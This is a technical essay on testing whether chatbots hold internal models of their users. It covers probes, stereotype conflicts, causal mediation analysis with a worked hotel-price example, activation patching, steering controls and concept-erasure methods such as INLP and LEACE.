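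It would also help to test the probe on an emoji the user didn't write. For example, a user could paste in a friend's message that ends with a smiley and ask how to reply. If the reading still moved towards "female", the probe would be responding to the emoji rather than to how the user writes.

### When stereotypes contradict the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided the problem with role-played conversations by training their probes only on introductions, in which the simulated user either states an attribute, such as being 16 years old, or reveals nothing. Food and hobbies never appeared in the training data, so the probes could not have learned from the labels that miso soup goes with "Asian". If a probe's output changes when miso soup comes up, the association must come from the language model.

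They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each starts with an introduction, followed by six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In some conversations, the user states one identity but asks questions stereotypically associated with another group. For example, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design.

When the conversation contained no stereotypes, Llama 3.1 8B retained stated attributes well, with probe accuracy above 90% throughout. For OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy for age fell to 67% by the end. When stereotypes conflicted with the stated attributes, Gemma 2 9B often failed to retain those attributes. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama was more stable, but its probe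 still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

The researchers also ran a check that needs no trained probe. They appended TalkTuner's sentence about the user and looked at which group the model gave the highest probability as the next word. The stereotypes also had a significant effect on Gemma by this measure for most groups, so the probes alone are unlikely to explain the result.

This result could still mean either that Gemma revised its picture of the user or that "miso soup" activates a general association with Asia that both measures pick up. The conversations can't separate these explanations because the user always eats the soup. A version in which the user is cooking for a colleague would be the equivalent of George and his friend.

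The answers give some indirect evidence. When users asked for things like book recommendations or a story about themselves, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often, in every combination of stated and stereotyped gender. So the gender stereotypes affected how the model treated the user. The researchers found no consistent increase for race, even though the race readings had changed a great deal.

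### Different cues for the same kind of user

If a network has one internal state for "the user is a woman", a woman's name, an explicit statement and a woman's earlier messages should all produce it, and a good probe should give similar readings for all three. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction about models' answers. They gave seven models ten personas, each defined by one age group, gender or ethnicity, and used six cues. Four cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt (the instructions that precede a chat) or the user's message. The other two were an earlier conversation written by a person and one written by a language model.

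The answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but most of that correlation probably reflects differences among the questions, which included salary advice, medical advice and moral judgements. For example, an engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier whatever the cue. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the choice of cue hardly matters.

The comparisons between personas varied much more. Weeber and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of task and attribute for each cue. They found significant differences between personas in 1 of the 24 with names in the system prompt, 20 with explicit statements in the user's message, and 9 with real human conversations. At least one other cue produced the same differences in only 2 of those 9. On two tasks, the difference between Black and white personas reversed direction between explicit statements and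 conversation histories.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, removed the influence of the questions by measuring how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without any cue. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The shifts therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it was meant to signal.

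Weeber and colleagues conclude that models don't appear to connect a conversation history, or even a name, with their internal representation of an explicitly stated identity. That would fit the poor results of probes trained on explicit cues and tested on natural conversations. But Weeber and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and they suggest that explicit statements may instead have a strong effect because a model treats "I am a woman" as a request to tailor the answer. In that case, two cues could lead to the same internal state and still produce different answers. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by training probes on one kind of cue and testing them on the others.

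### What a passed test leaves open

A probe is very likely detecting something about the user if it ignores George's friend, beats a text classifier on misleading messages, and gives the same reading for a name as for an explicit statement. The model's answer could still depend on something else. In their talk, Viégas and Wattenberg treated what the answer depends on as a separate question, and they moved from car brands to editing the activations to address it.

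Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments show that a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use for a given question. After a text had moved on to the next character, they could still read the previous character's traits from the activations. Qwen3-32B used this information to work out who came after whom in the list and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. To answer whether anyone in the story was tall, however, it used the tokens where the text had described the character, even though the later activations also contained the answer. Similarly, a wealth probe could respond correctly to every car brand while the chatbot's choice of flights depended only on the word "cheapest" in the request.

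## What does it mean for an internal state to mediate an answer?

A user mentions a yacht and asks for a hotel, and the chatbot suggests an expensive one. If the mention of a yacht led the network to represent the user as rich, and that representation led it to suggest a more expensive hotel, then the representation is an internal state that *mediates* the answer. If the network instead associated "yacht" directly with "luxury hotel", its representation of the user did not affect the answer. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of a cue, such as the yacht, passes through a given internal state.

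### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the definitions with a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, which may also affect the disease, so the drug can work by itself or through the aspirin. To measure the drug's own effect, one can hold aspirin intake constant and compare patients with and without the drug. The effect through aspirin is harder to isolate, because holding variables constant doesn't remove the drug's own effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and ask how patients' outcomes would change if each took as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, so that any change comes from the aspirin.

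For a chatbot, the cue takes the place of the drug, the internal state takes the place of the aspirin, and some measure of the answer takes the place of the patient's health. Let x0 and x1 be two versions of the cue. M0 is the value of the state when the network processes x0, and M1 is its value for x1. Y(x, M) is the measure of the answer when the text contains x and the state has the value M. Then:

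total effect = Y(x1, M1) − Y(x0, M0)

natural direct effect = Y(x1, M0) − Y(x0, M0)

natural indirect effect = Y(x0, M1) − Y(x0, M0)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the cue changes but the state stays as it was. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the cue stays the same but the state takes the value that the other cue would have produced. These effects are called "natural" because the state only takes values that the cues themselves produce. TalkTuner's buttons don't meet this condition, because the team chose how far to push the activations.

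"Direct" only means "by some route other than M". If a network has two representations of the user's wealth and M covers only one of them, the influence of the other counts as direct.

The two effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl recounts an older example about a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. Similarly, a cue's effect on an answer through the user model might cancel its effect by another route, so a total effect of zero doesn't rule out mediation.

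### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a hotel after mentioning either a camping trip (x0) or a week on their yacht (x1). Y is the average price per night, in dollars, of the hotels the chatbot suggests over many runs. M is an internal state that researchers suspect represents the user's wealth.

| Text mentions | State comes from | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Camping (x0) | Camping run (M0) | 120 |
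| Yacht (x1) | Yacht run (M1) | 300 |
| Camping (x0) | Yacht run (M1) | 250 |
| Yacht (x1) | Camping run (M0) | 160 |

The top two rows are ordinary runs, and the bottom two are mixed cases. The total effect of the yacht is 300 − 120 = 180. The indirect effect is 250 − 120 = 130, and the direct effect is 160 − 120 = 40. So most of the yacht's effect passes through the state, but some of it would remain if the state didn't change.

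The direct and indirect effects add up to 170, which is 10 less than the total. The missing 10 is an interaction between the cue and the state. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper on medical statistics, gives the general formula:

interaction = Y(x1, M1) − Y(x0, M1) − Y(x1, M0) + Y(x0, M0)

Here that is 300 − 250 − 160 + 120 = 10, because the word "yacht" adds 40 to the price when the state is M0 but 50 when it is M1.

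Pearl proved that the total effect equals exactly the indirect effect of going from x0 to x1 minus the direct effect of going back from x1 to x0. Going back while the state stays at M1 changes the price by 250 − 300 = −50, so the total effect is 130 − (−50) = 180. In a linear system, going back has the opposite effect to going forward, so the direct and indirect effects of going forward also add up to the total. Neural networks aren't linear, so this sum may fail for them. For the same reason, there is no single answer to how much of the effect the state mediates. Changing the state adds 130 to the camping price, or 72% of the total effect, but 140 to the yacht price, or 78%.

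The interaction is small in this example, but it could be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. If the hotel example worked this way, both mixed cases would give 120, and only the yacht together with its own state would give 300. Someone who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the state didn't matter.

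### Running the mixed cases

In medicine, nobody can observe the mixed cases. Researchers can only find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug by giving them the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. They instead estimate averages over many people, which requires strong assumptions. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* lists four. The first three are that there are no unmeasured common causes of the treatment and the mediator, the treatment and the outcome, or the mediator and the outcome. The fourth is that the treatment doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. According to *Mediated probabilities of causation*, even a randomised experiment can't enforce a closely related assumption.

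These assumptions can fail in practice. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* examines whether bystander resuscitation helps patients only by restarting the heart. In that study, the initial heart rhythm violates the fourth assumption because medical staff record it after compressions begin, and the compressions may have changed it.

With a language model, we can run the mixed cases by patching. We save M1 from the run on the yacht message, then overwrite M0 with it in the run on the camping message. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and pointed out the advantage that the same sentence can go through the network under any intervention.

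One study tested gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave some of the network's activations the values they had for "man".

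The two prompts determine what such an experiment measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between these prompts locates activations related to the landmark, while patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate activations related to the language. If the yacht message were also longer or more formal than the camping message, the experiment would mix the effects of several differences. Repeating the runs or comparing probabilities can address the noise that remains if the chatbot picks its words at random.

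### Choosing the state

Researchers have to choose which activations in a network make up M, whereas aspirin is already defined before a study starts. A careless choice can make mediation trivially true. If researchers replace the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, with the one from the yacht message, the later layers receive nothing from the camping message. The next token will be exactly what it would have been after the yacht message. The indirect effect then equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero, whatever the network represents. Vig and colleagues note that when they replaced all the neurons in their study at once, the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition.

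An internal state therefore mediates every answer a transformer gives. The interesting claim is that a small part of the activations, which one can reasonably interpret as representing the user, accounts for much of the effect.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews which parts of a model could be treated as mediators. A model has few enough layers to test every one, but a layer encodes many things at once, and replacing it has side effects. Single neurons are also easy to list and test, though a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction or a larger subspace can correspond more closely to one concept. Because there are infinitely many directions, researchers have to train a probe or another tool to find a promising one.

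To patch a single direction w of length 1, one replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it:

h ← h0 + (w · (h1 − h0)) w

Here h0 comes from the camping run and h1 from the yacht run. The formula resembles steering, but the yacht run determines the size of the change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the version of the formula for several directions at once.

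Testing small parts one by one can also miss a mediator. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, replacing all the neurons together had an average effect of 112.3, but their separate effects added up to only 4.0. Measuring bias as a ratio may explain some of this gap, since many small changes that multiply can produce a large one. Still, replacing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them.

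Vig and colleagues found something similar for attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way. Ten heads had as much effect as all 144 together, partly because many of the other 134 reduced the effect.

Even a small M can fail to represent the user. Suppose that just before the answer, some direction encodes "suggest an expensive hotel". Patching it would greatly change the price, but the direction represents the answer, not the user. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Patching the later neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already includes the results of the earlier computation. A large indirect effect therefore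 shows that the effect passes through a state, but not that the network represents the user there.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Putting the yacht state into the camping run raises the price from 120 to 250, so the state is largely *sufficient* to change the answer, even without a yacht in the text. The state is also largely *necessary*, because putting the camping state into the yacht run lowers the price from 300 to 160, which removes most of the yacht's effect.

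In the hotel example the two results nearly agree, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither implies the other, and they use logic gates to show why. If an answer requires both A and B, removing A loses the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If either one is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but removing A changes nothing because B is still there.

The second arrangement could easily occur with user models. If a network represents the user's wealth in two places and either one alone leads to an expensive hotel, patching one of them into the camping run would raise the price to 300, but removing the same one from the yacht run would leave the price at 300. A panel that reads this representation would show something that can change the answer but wasn't necessary for it.

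A removal test may also understate a state's ordinary role, because other parts of the network can compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. With that much compensation, removing a state that normally produces an entire effect could reduce the effect by only about 30%.

The meaning of "without the state" also matters. Researchers can set the activations to zero, to their average over many texts, or to their values from another conversation. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend values from another conversation, because this allows precise comparisons and tends to keep the network closer to its normal operation. For the hotel question, "without the yacht's effect on the state" is a much clearer comparison than "without any picture of the user", since a network may make some default assumption about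 the user in every conversation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter about necessity. They treat it as a claim about what would have happened for a particular input, which requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. They still regard patching in both directions as a practical step. Their warning about steering is more relevant to TalkTuner. When adding a direction changes the answers, researchers have found a way to control the model, but the direction may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the network doesn't normally use. The success of TalkTuner's buttons likewise shows that they can control the model, but it doesn't show that a user's own cues would lose their effect without the internal state the buttons change.

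### Interchange interventions

A stricter test checks whether the state plays its hypothesized role across many combinations of inputs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum of the first two numbers at some location L and then adds the third. They copy the activations at L from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L already holds the sum of all three, the output would more likely be 15. Knowing only that the output changed wouldn't distinguish these cases.

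Such a swap is called an *interchange intervention*. If every swap, for every pair of inputs, gives the result that the simple procedure predicts, the procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network. A causal abstraction is a simpler description whose parts correspond to parts of the network and respond to interventions in the same way.

Real networks rarely match a hypothesis this closely. Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a version of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They hypothesized that BERT works out how corresponding phrases in the two sentences relate, then uses that relation in its verdict. They took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs. For almost every kind of phrase, the hypothesis held on a sizeable subset of the examples, but not on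 all of them.

They also trained probes for comparison. For one kind of phrase, the probes detected the relation at nearly all the locations tested, and measuring selectivity made no real difference. In the interventions, the relation affected the verdict in the predicted way at only a few locations. Similarly, a probe for wealth might succeed at dozens of layers and positions in a chatbot, even if only a few of them influence its advice.

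For a user model, the simple procedure could have a single variable, the user's wealth, which the chatbot infers from any cue and combines with any request. Suppose a student asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and researchers replace the supposed wealth state with its value from another conversation. The hypothesis makes these predictions:

| Conversation that supplies the state | Predicted answer to the student |
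|---|---|
| A yacht owner asks for a hotel | An expensive hotel in Lisbon |
| A yacht owner asks for a wine | An expensive hotel in Lisbon |
| Someone who has inherited a fortune asks for a hotel | An expensive hotel in Lisbon |
| Someone whose friend George owns a yacht asks for a hotel | Little or no change |
| Another student asks for a car | Little or no change |

The wine conversation tests whether the state holds a fact about the user or a partly formed answer. A state that encoded "suggest an expensive hotel" shouldn't occur in a conversation about wine. The inheritance example tests whether different cues lead to the same state, and the George example tests whether the state only reflects the word "yacht". George and his car served the same purpose for probes, but here the test is whether the chatbot's answer responds correctly.

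Huang and colleagues score such tests by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer (0.8 if 80 of 100 do). *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a more general account of the theory, uses the same measure for approximate matches. A high score is informative only if the test includes enough swaps that should change the answer, since a state with no influence would pass every "no change" row. Even then, a high score doesn't prove that the chosen state is the only one that would pass.

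### The state and the display

Suppose all these tests succeed, and a state that represents wealth does mediate the chatbot's choice of hotel. The panel beside the chat still may not show that state. The tests provide evidence about the network, and we need separate evidence that the readout reports the state they identified.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a probe can display information that the network doesn't represent, using the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. A powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, using rules it learned during its own training. It would then display the right board even if the network represented no board at all. The network might also represent the board in one way while the probe computed it in another. A wealth probe that only detects the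 word "yacht" would fail in a similar way.

Ordinary conversations can't reveal this, because the word and the state change together. The mixed cases can:

| Text | State | Price | A display of the state | A display of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | Camping | 120 | Not rich | Not rich |
| Yacht | Yacht | 300 | Rich | Rich |
| Camping | Yacht | 250 | Rich | Not rich |
| Yacht | Camping | 160 | Not rich | Rich |

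To support the claim about the display, researchers would patch the mediating state and check that the reading changes with it. They would then change the words while holding the state fixed and check that the reading doesn't change. These checks are informative only if the readout takes its input from somewhere other than the activations the researchers replaced, because a probe that reads exactly the direction they patched will follow the patch automatically. TalkTuner's panel reads activations after an extra sentence about the user, so the checks would be informative for that panel.

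To support the claim about the network, researchers need to test how the answers change when they patch the internal state in both directions, using several cues and several kinds of request. A probe's accuracy alone supports neither claim. Researchers often blur such differences in their wording. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports.

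Reading a state that mediates the answer also has a practical benefit. Huang and colleagues predicted whether language models would answer correctly on five kinds of task, then changed the inputs, for example by replacing dollar signs with lira signs. Predictions based on states with a known causal role held up better than those from ordinary probes or the model's own confidence. Their best method improved the average score on changed inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods. The study predicted correctness rather than user attributes, but a display faces a similar problem because real users will write things that weren't in its training conversations.

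## What happens to the answers when the user model is changed or erased?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues, the group that built TalkTuner, tried to trace the whole path from a user's attributes to the chatbot's answer. They presented the study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, as a workshop poster with the heading "User Model is Causal in All Tested LLMs". The study covers the dashboard's four attributes and several open-weight chatbots, whose weights anyone can download and edit.

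### From the attribute to the state, and from the state to the answer

The first step is to measure how a user's attributes affect the internal state. As with TalkTuner, the researchers trained linear probes on conversations with role-played users, this time for each chatbot. The probes accurately told the groups apart.

The researchers deleted individual words from the user's message and recorded how much each deletion changed the probe's prediction. If deleting "grandchildren" lowered the score for "older adult" more than deleting any other word, "grandchildren" would be the main cue. This measure helps explain a prediction to a user, but it doesn't show whether the word affected the answer, because the researchers compared only the probe's outputs with and without the word, not the model's answers.

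The second step measures how the state affects the answers. For each of 120 requests, the researchers moved the activations along the probe's weight vector, as TalkTuner's buttons do, and compared the chatbot's answers. The edits had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. When the researchers gradually pushed the state towards higher socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items also rose gradually. A gradual rise is better evidence than a single jump in price, which might only mean that a large edit had disrupted the model.

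They also tested the gender probe on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. Although the probe had been trained only on role-played users, it was right 89.5% of the time. This partly answers the objection that such probes merely learn how a language model portrays women and men. Comparing the result with the scores of a constant guess and a text-only classifier would make the answer stronger. Even with those comparisons, the Reddit result would concern only the link from the user to the internal state.

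### Do the two steps estimate an indirect effect?

They show that both links exist, but together they don't measure the size of an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because Chen and colleagues chose how far to move the state.

If the system were linear, one could estimate a message's effect on the answer by multiplying its effect on the probe's score by the score's effect on the answer. Suppose a wealth probe's score is 1 after a message about camping and 3 after a message about a yacht. An edit raises the score from 1 to 9, and the suggested hotel price rises from $120 to $280. That is $20 per point, so the yacht message's 2-point increase would raise the price by $40. But if the price changes only with scores above 5, the 2-point increase has no effect, while the same edit still raises the price by $160. The gradual rise in prices makes a sharp threshold less likely, but it doesn't show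 that ordinary conversations produce scores in the range where prices rise.

The match between the intervention's effect and the effect of stating the attribute is also inconclusive, because the two can work in different ways. Telling a chatbot that the user is rich makes its suggestions more expensive, and so would pushing it along a direction that encodes "expensive". Weeber and colleagues suggested that a statement such as "I am rich" may also work differently from the cues in an ordinary conversation.

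Patching between matched conversations with and without a cue would give the missing estimate. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract than in the poster's heading, writing that the mediation analysis "suggests" a causal role.

Researchers can't patch a model's activations without access to them. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's inference about the user's background as a mediator that nobody can set directly, and introduces a method called indirect intervention to estimate its effect.

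### Locating and removing the effect of a cue

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to the missing estimate. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations, each with several versions that followed the same outline. One version contained implicit cues associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games, but never named the group. Another had neutral filler in place of the cues. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

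The tests covered five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and nine kinds of cue. Depending on the model, four to seven of the nine cues changed the recommendations significantly. Cues for Black users and for children did so in all five models, and cues for white users did so in none.

To find where the effect passes through the network, they ran the neutral conversation and replaced the residual stream at its last token, in one layer at a time, with the one from the cued conversation. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

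score = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / (JSD(neutral, cued) + 0.005)

If the neutral and cued runs differ by 0.20, and the patched run differs from the cued run by 0.05, the layer scores about 0.76. They limited scores to the range from 0 to 1, ranked the layers, and kept the ten best for each kind of cue. They therefore report the location as the last token of the prompt, in the layers where patching comes closest to reproducing the cued output.

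This swap uses activations that a real cue produced, unlike an edit whose strength the researchers choose. But the researchers replaced all the activations at that position, so the swap may include much more than a representation of the user. In the last layer, the score must be exactly 1, because those activations alone determine the next token. In layers close to the output, the activations may already encode the first film title. In conversations where the cue had a large effect, most of the difference in probabilities came from the first pieces of titles associated with the group. The swap therefore locates the difference between two answers, but a representation of the user may be only part of that difference or absent from it.

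Yan and colleagues also measured how far each cue moved the activations in these layers. The distance correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. This is weaker evidence than such a high correlation would usually be, because they had selected the layers where changing the activations changes the output. One would expect larger shifts in those layers to accompany larger changes in the recommendations, whatever the activations represent.

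For the removal test, they used three of the models and conversations with two kinds of cue, such as race and age. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral activations to get one direction per attribute, took out any overlap with the other attribute's direction, and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction v, the edit is:

h ← h − α (v · h) v

At α = 1, nothing remains along v. At α = 5, the component becomes −4 times its original value, so the edit no longer removes the cue's direction but reverses it strongly. The difference matters for the results, which give the change in the share of the five films that fit a stereotype of any group within the target attribute:

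| Model | Target attribute | Other cue present | Exact removal (α = 1) | Best strength tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | −0.059 | −0.130 (α = 4) |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Gender | −0.019 | −0.092 (α = 5) |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Race | −0.009 | −0.169 (α = 5) |
| Llama-3-8B | Race | Gender | −0.017 | −0.030 (α = 2) |

A change of −0.169 is a little less than one film per list. It is the largest effect in the study, but it almost disappears when the edit only removes the direction. Qwen's results for race are smaller but more convincing because they are significant under this exact removal. The targeted films became significantly rarer in seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute and accompanying cue.

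The study also compared these edits with a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. The edits usually had the larger effect when measured by the distance between the films' plot descriptions. For gender and age on Llama, however, the prompt lowered the share of stereotyped films by 0.054 to 0.076, while the edits didn't lower it.

It is unclear whether the removed direction represents the user. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer a demographic identity, and they say their design can't separate such an inference from the topics that come with the cues. A model might associate Kwanzaa directly with films by Black directors, without inferring the user's race. One of their measurements suggests that topics account for much of what changes. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, they could reconstruct the combined change in activations fairly well from the changes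 each cue produced alone in the same scenario (a fit of 0.646, where 1 is perfect). When they used single-cue changes from a different scenario for the same groups, the fit fell to 0.095, so most of what a cue changes is particular to the conversation.

A robustness check at the end of the paper offers better support for a user model. It computed the direction from conversations that state the demographic outright, so the direction should depend less on implicit cues such as Kwanzaa or playground games. Removing it still moved the film descriptions away from those the implicit cue produced, in all nine combinations tested. The effect was usually smaller than with the original direction, and in one case on Mistral it was close to that of a random direction. The check also used the best strength for each combination, and at that strength part of the effect may come from disturbing the model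 in general. Even so, the result is some evidence that stated and implied identities share a direction that affects the answers.

### Controls for an edit

Activations are easy to disturb, and an edit can change an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. A convincing experiment needs at least these controls:

- Random vectors of equal size. Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output, so the intended edit has to do more than a random one. What must be equal is the change in the activations. Yan and colleagues first removed a random direction of the same length as v, which had almost no effect. But a random direction among thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the activations, so removing it changes almost nothing. They then matched the size of the change itself. At exact removal on Qwen, the share of race-associated films fell by 0.060 with the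 real direction and rose by 0.009 with the random one. At α = 5, the matched random edit also shifted the film descriptions.
- An unrelated attribute. A random vector may point somewhere the network never uses, which makes it an easy control to beat. If pushing a chatbot towards "older adult" raises hotel prices as much as pushing it towards "rich", the wealth edit hasn't shown anything specific about wealth. Yan and colleagues checked whether removing one attribute affected films associated with the other. In three of their seven successful cases it didn't. In Qwen's clearest case, films associated with race and with age became rarer together.
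- Several strengths. A gradual response is more informative than one success at a strength that the researchers picked because it worked. The tested range should include the values that real conversations produce.
- Fluency and ability. A damaged model may recommend cheaper hotels because it can no longer follow the request. Yan and colleagues asked 500 exam questions with the edit switched on, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at exact removal and 2.8 at α = 5. Multiple-choice questions can miss damage to longer text, so someone should also check the text for repetition, broken sentences and answers to the wrong question.
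- A judge who doesn't know the condition. Someone who knows that an answer comes from the "rich" edit is more likely to find it luxurious. GPT-4o labelled the films in Yan and colleagues' study one title at a time, without the conversation or the edit behind it. One of the researchers relabelled 90 titles without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed on 93% for race, 83% for gender and only 63% for age.

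Swapping activations between two conversations also transfers information about their wording, so it needs a further control. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) studied sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", in which replacing "successful" with "available" changes who "he" is. Swapping activations between these two versions changed the model's choice of who "he" was, but swapping them between versions with "available" and "accessible", which mean nearly the same thing here, had no significant effect. A similar control for a user model could swap activations between two conversations that imply equal wealth in different words.

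Researchers also need to check that the edit changed the intended attribute. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with separate probes, trained on data not used to design the edit. They measure *completeness*, how fully the edit changes the target property, and *selectivity*, how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.64.

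One study tested six editing methods on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". No method was reliable in every layer, and every method involved a tradeoff between fully changing the targeted property and leaving other properties intact. More reliable edits also had larger effects on the model's answers, so a weak effect may be due to a poor edit.

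A probe may also divide the activations in a way that doesn't match how the network uses them. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this by working backwards from the output to find the change in activations that would make one next word more likely and another less likely. Their edits were more reliable than earlier ones on grammatical tasks. The method is less suitable for testing a user model, because an edit designed to produce the word "expensive" will make the model recommend an expensive hotel whether or not it represents the user's wealth.

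### How erasure works

Steering and patching give the state a new value. Erasure removes the information about the attribute to test whether a cue still affects the answer without it.

An early method for language models is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to reduce bias. To erase gender, it goes through these steps:

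1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
2. Subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the classifier's weights, h ← h − (w · h) w, with w scaled to length 1. The classifier is now useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

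Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of erasure to word vectors with a male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still predict it 85.0% of the time, so the vectors still contained gender information in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

Each round of INLP also removes at least one dimension, and erasing an attribute with dozens of categories can remove hundreds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the rounds with a single projection that removes the direction between the group averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

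Belrose and colleagues found the smallest sufficient edit in *LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. (A classifier counts as beating the guess here if it achieves a lower expected loss, for any convex measure of loss.) It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

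1. Whiten the activations. This rescales and recombines the dimensions so that all have equal variance and none are correlated.
2. In the whitened space, find the part of each vector that lies along the difference between the groups.
3. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it.

For two groups, these steps reduce to a single formula:

h ← h − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

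Here d is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction is a single number that sets how far h moves along d. When h is the average for women or the average for men, this moves it exactly to μ.

Yan and colleagues' edit at α = 1 is similar to this but simpler. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a single steering direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every dimension and no correlations between them. Real activations don't generally meet these conditions, so removing one direction may leave some of the attribute behind or take out more than necessary.

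LEACE can also miss information about an attribute when conversations cover many topics. Suppose women score +1 and men −1 on some dimension when they ask about travel, and the reverse when they ask about cooking. If each group asks about the two topics equally often, both averages are zero and LEACE leaves the dimension unchanged. A network that uses the topic can still infer the user's gender from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall protection from a stricter kind that holds within each category of the task. For a chatbot, the stricter kind would require the attribute to be undetectable within each topic.

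### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP, originally a method for reducing bias, to test what information a network uses. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

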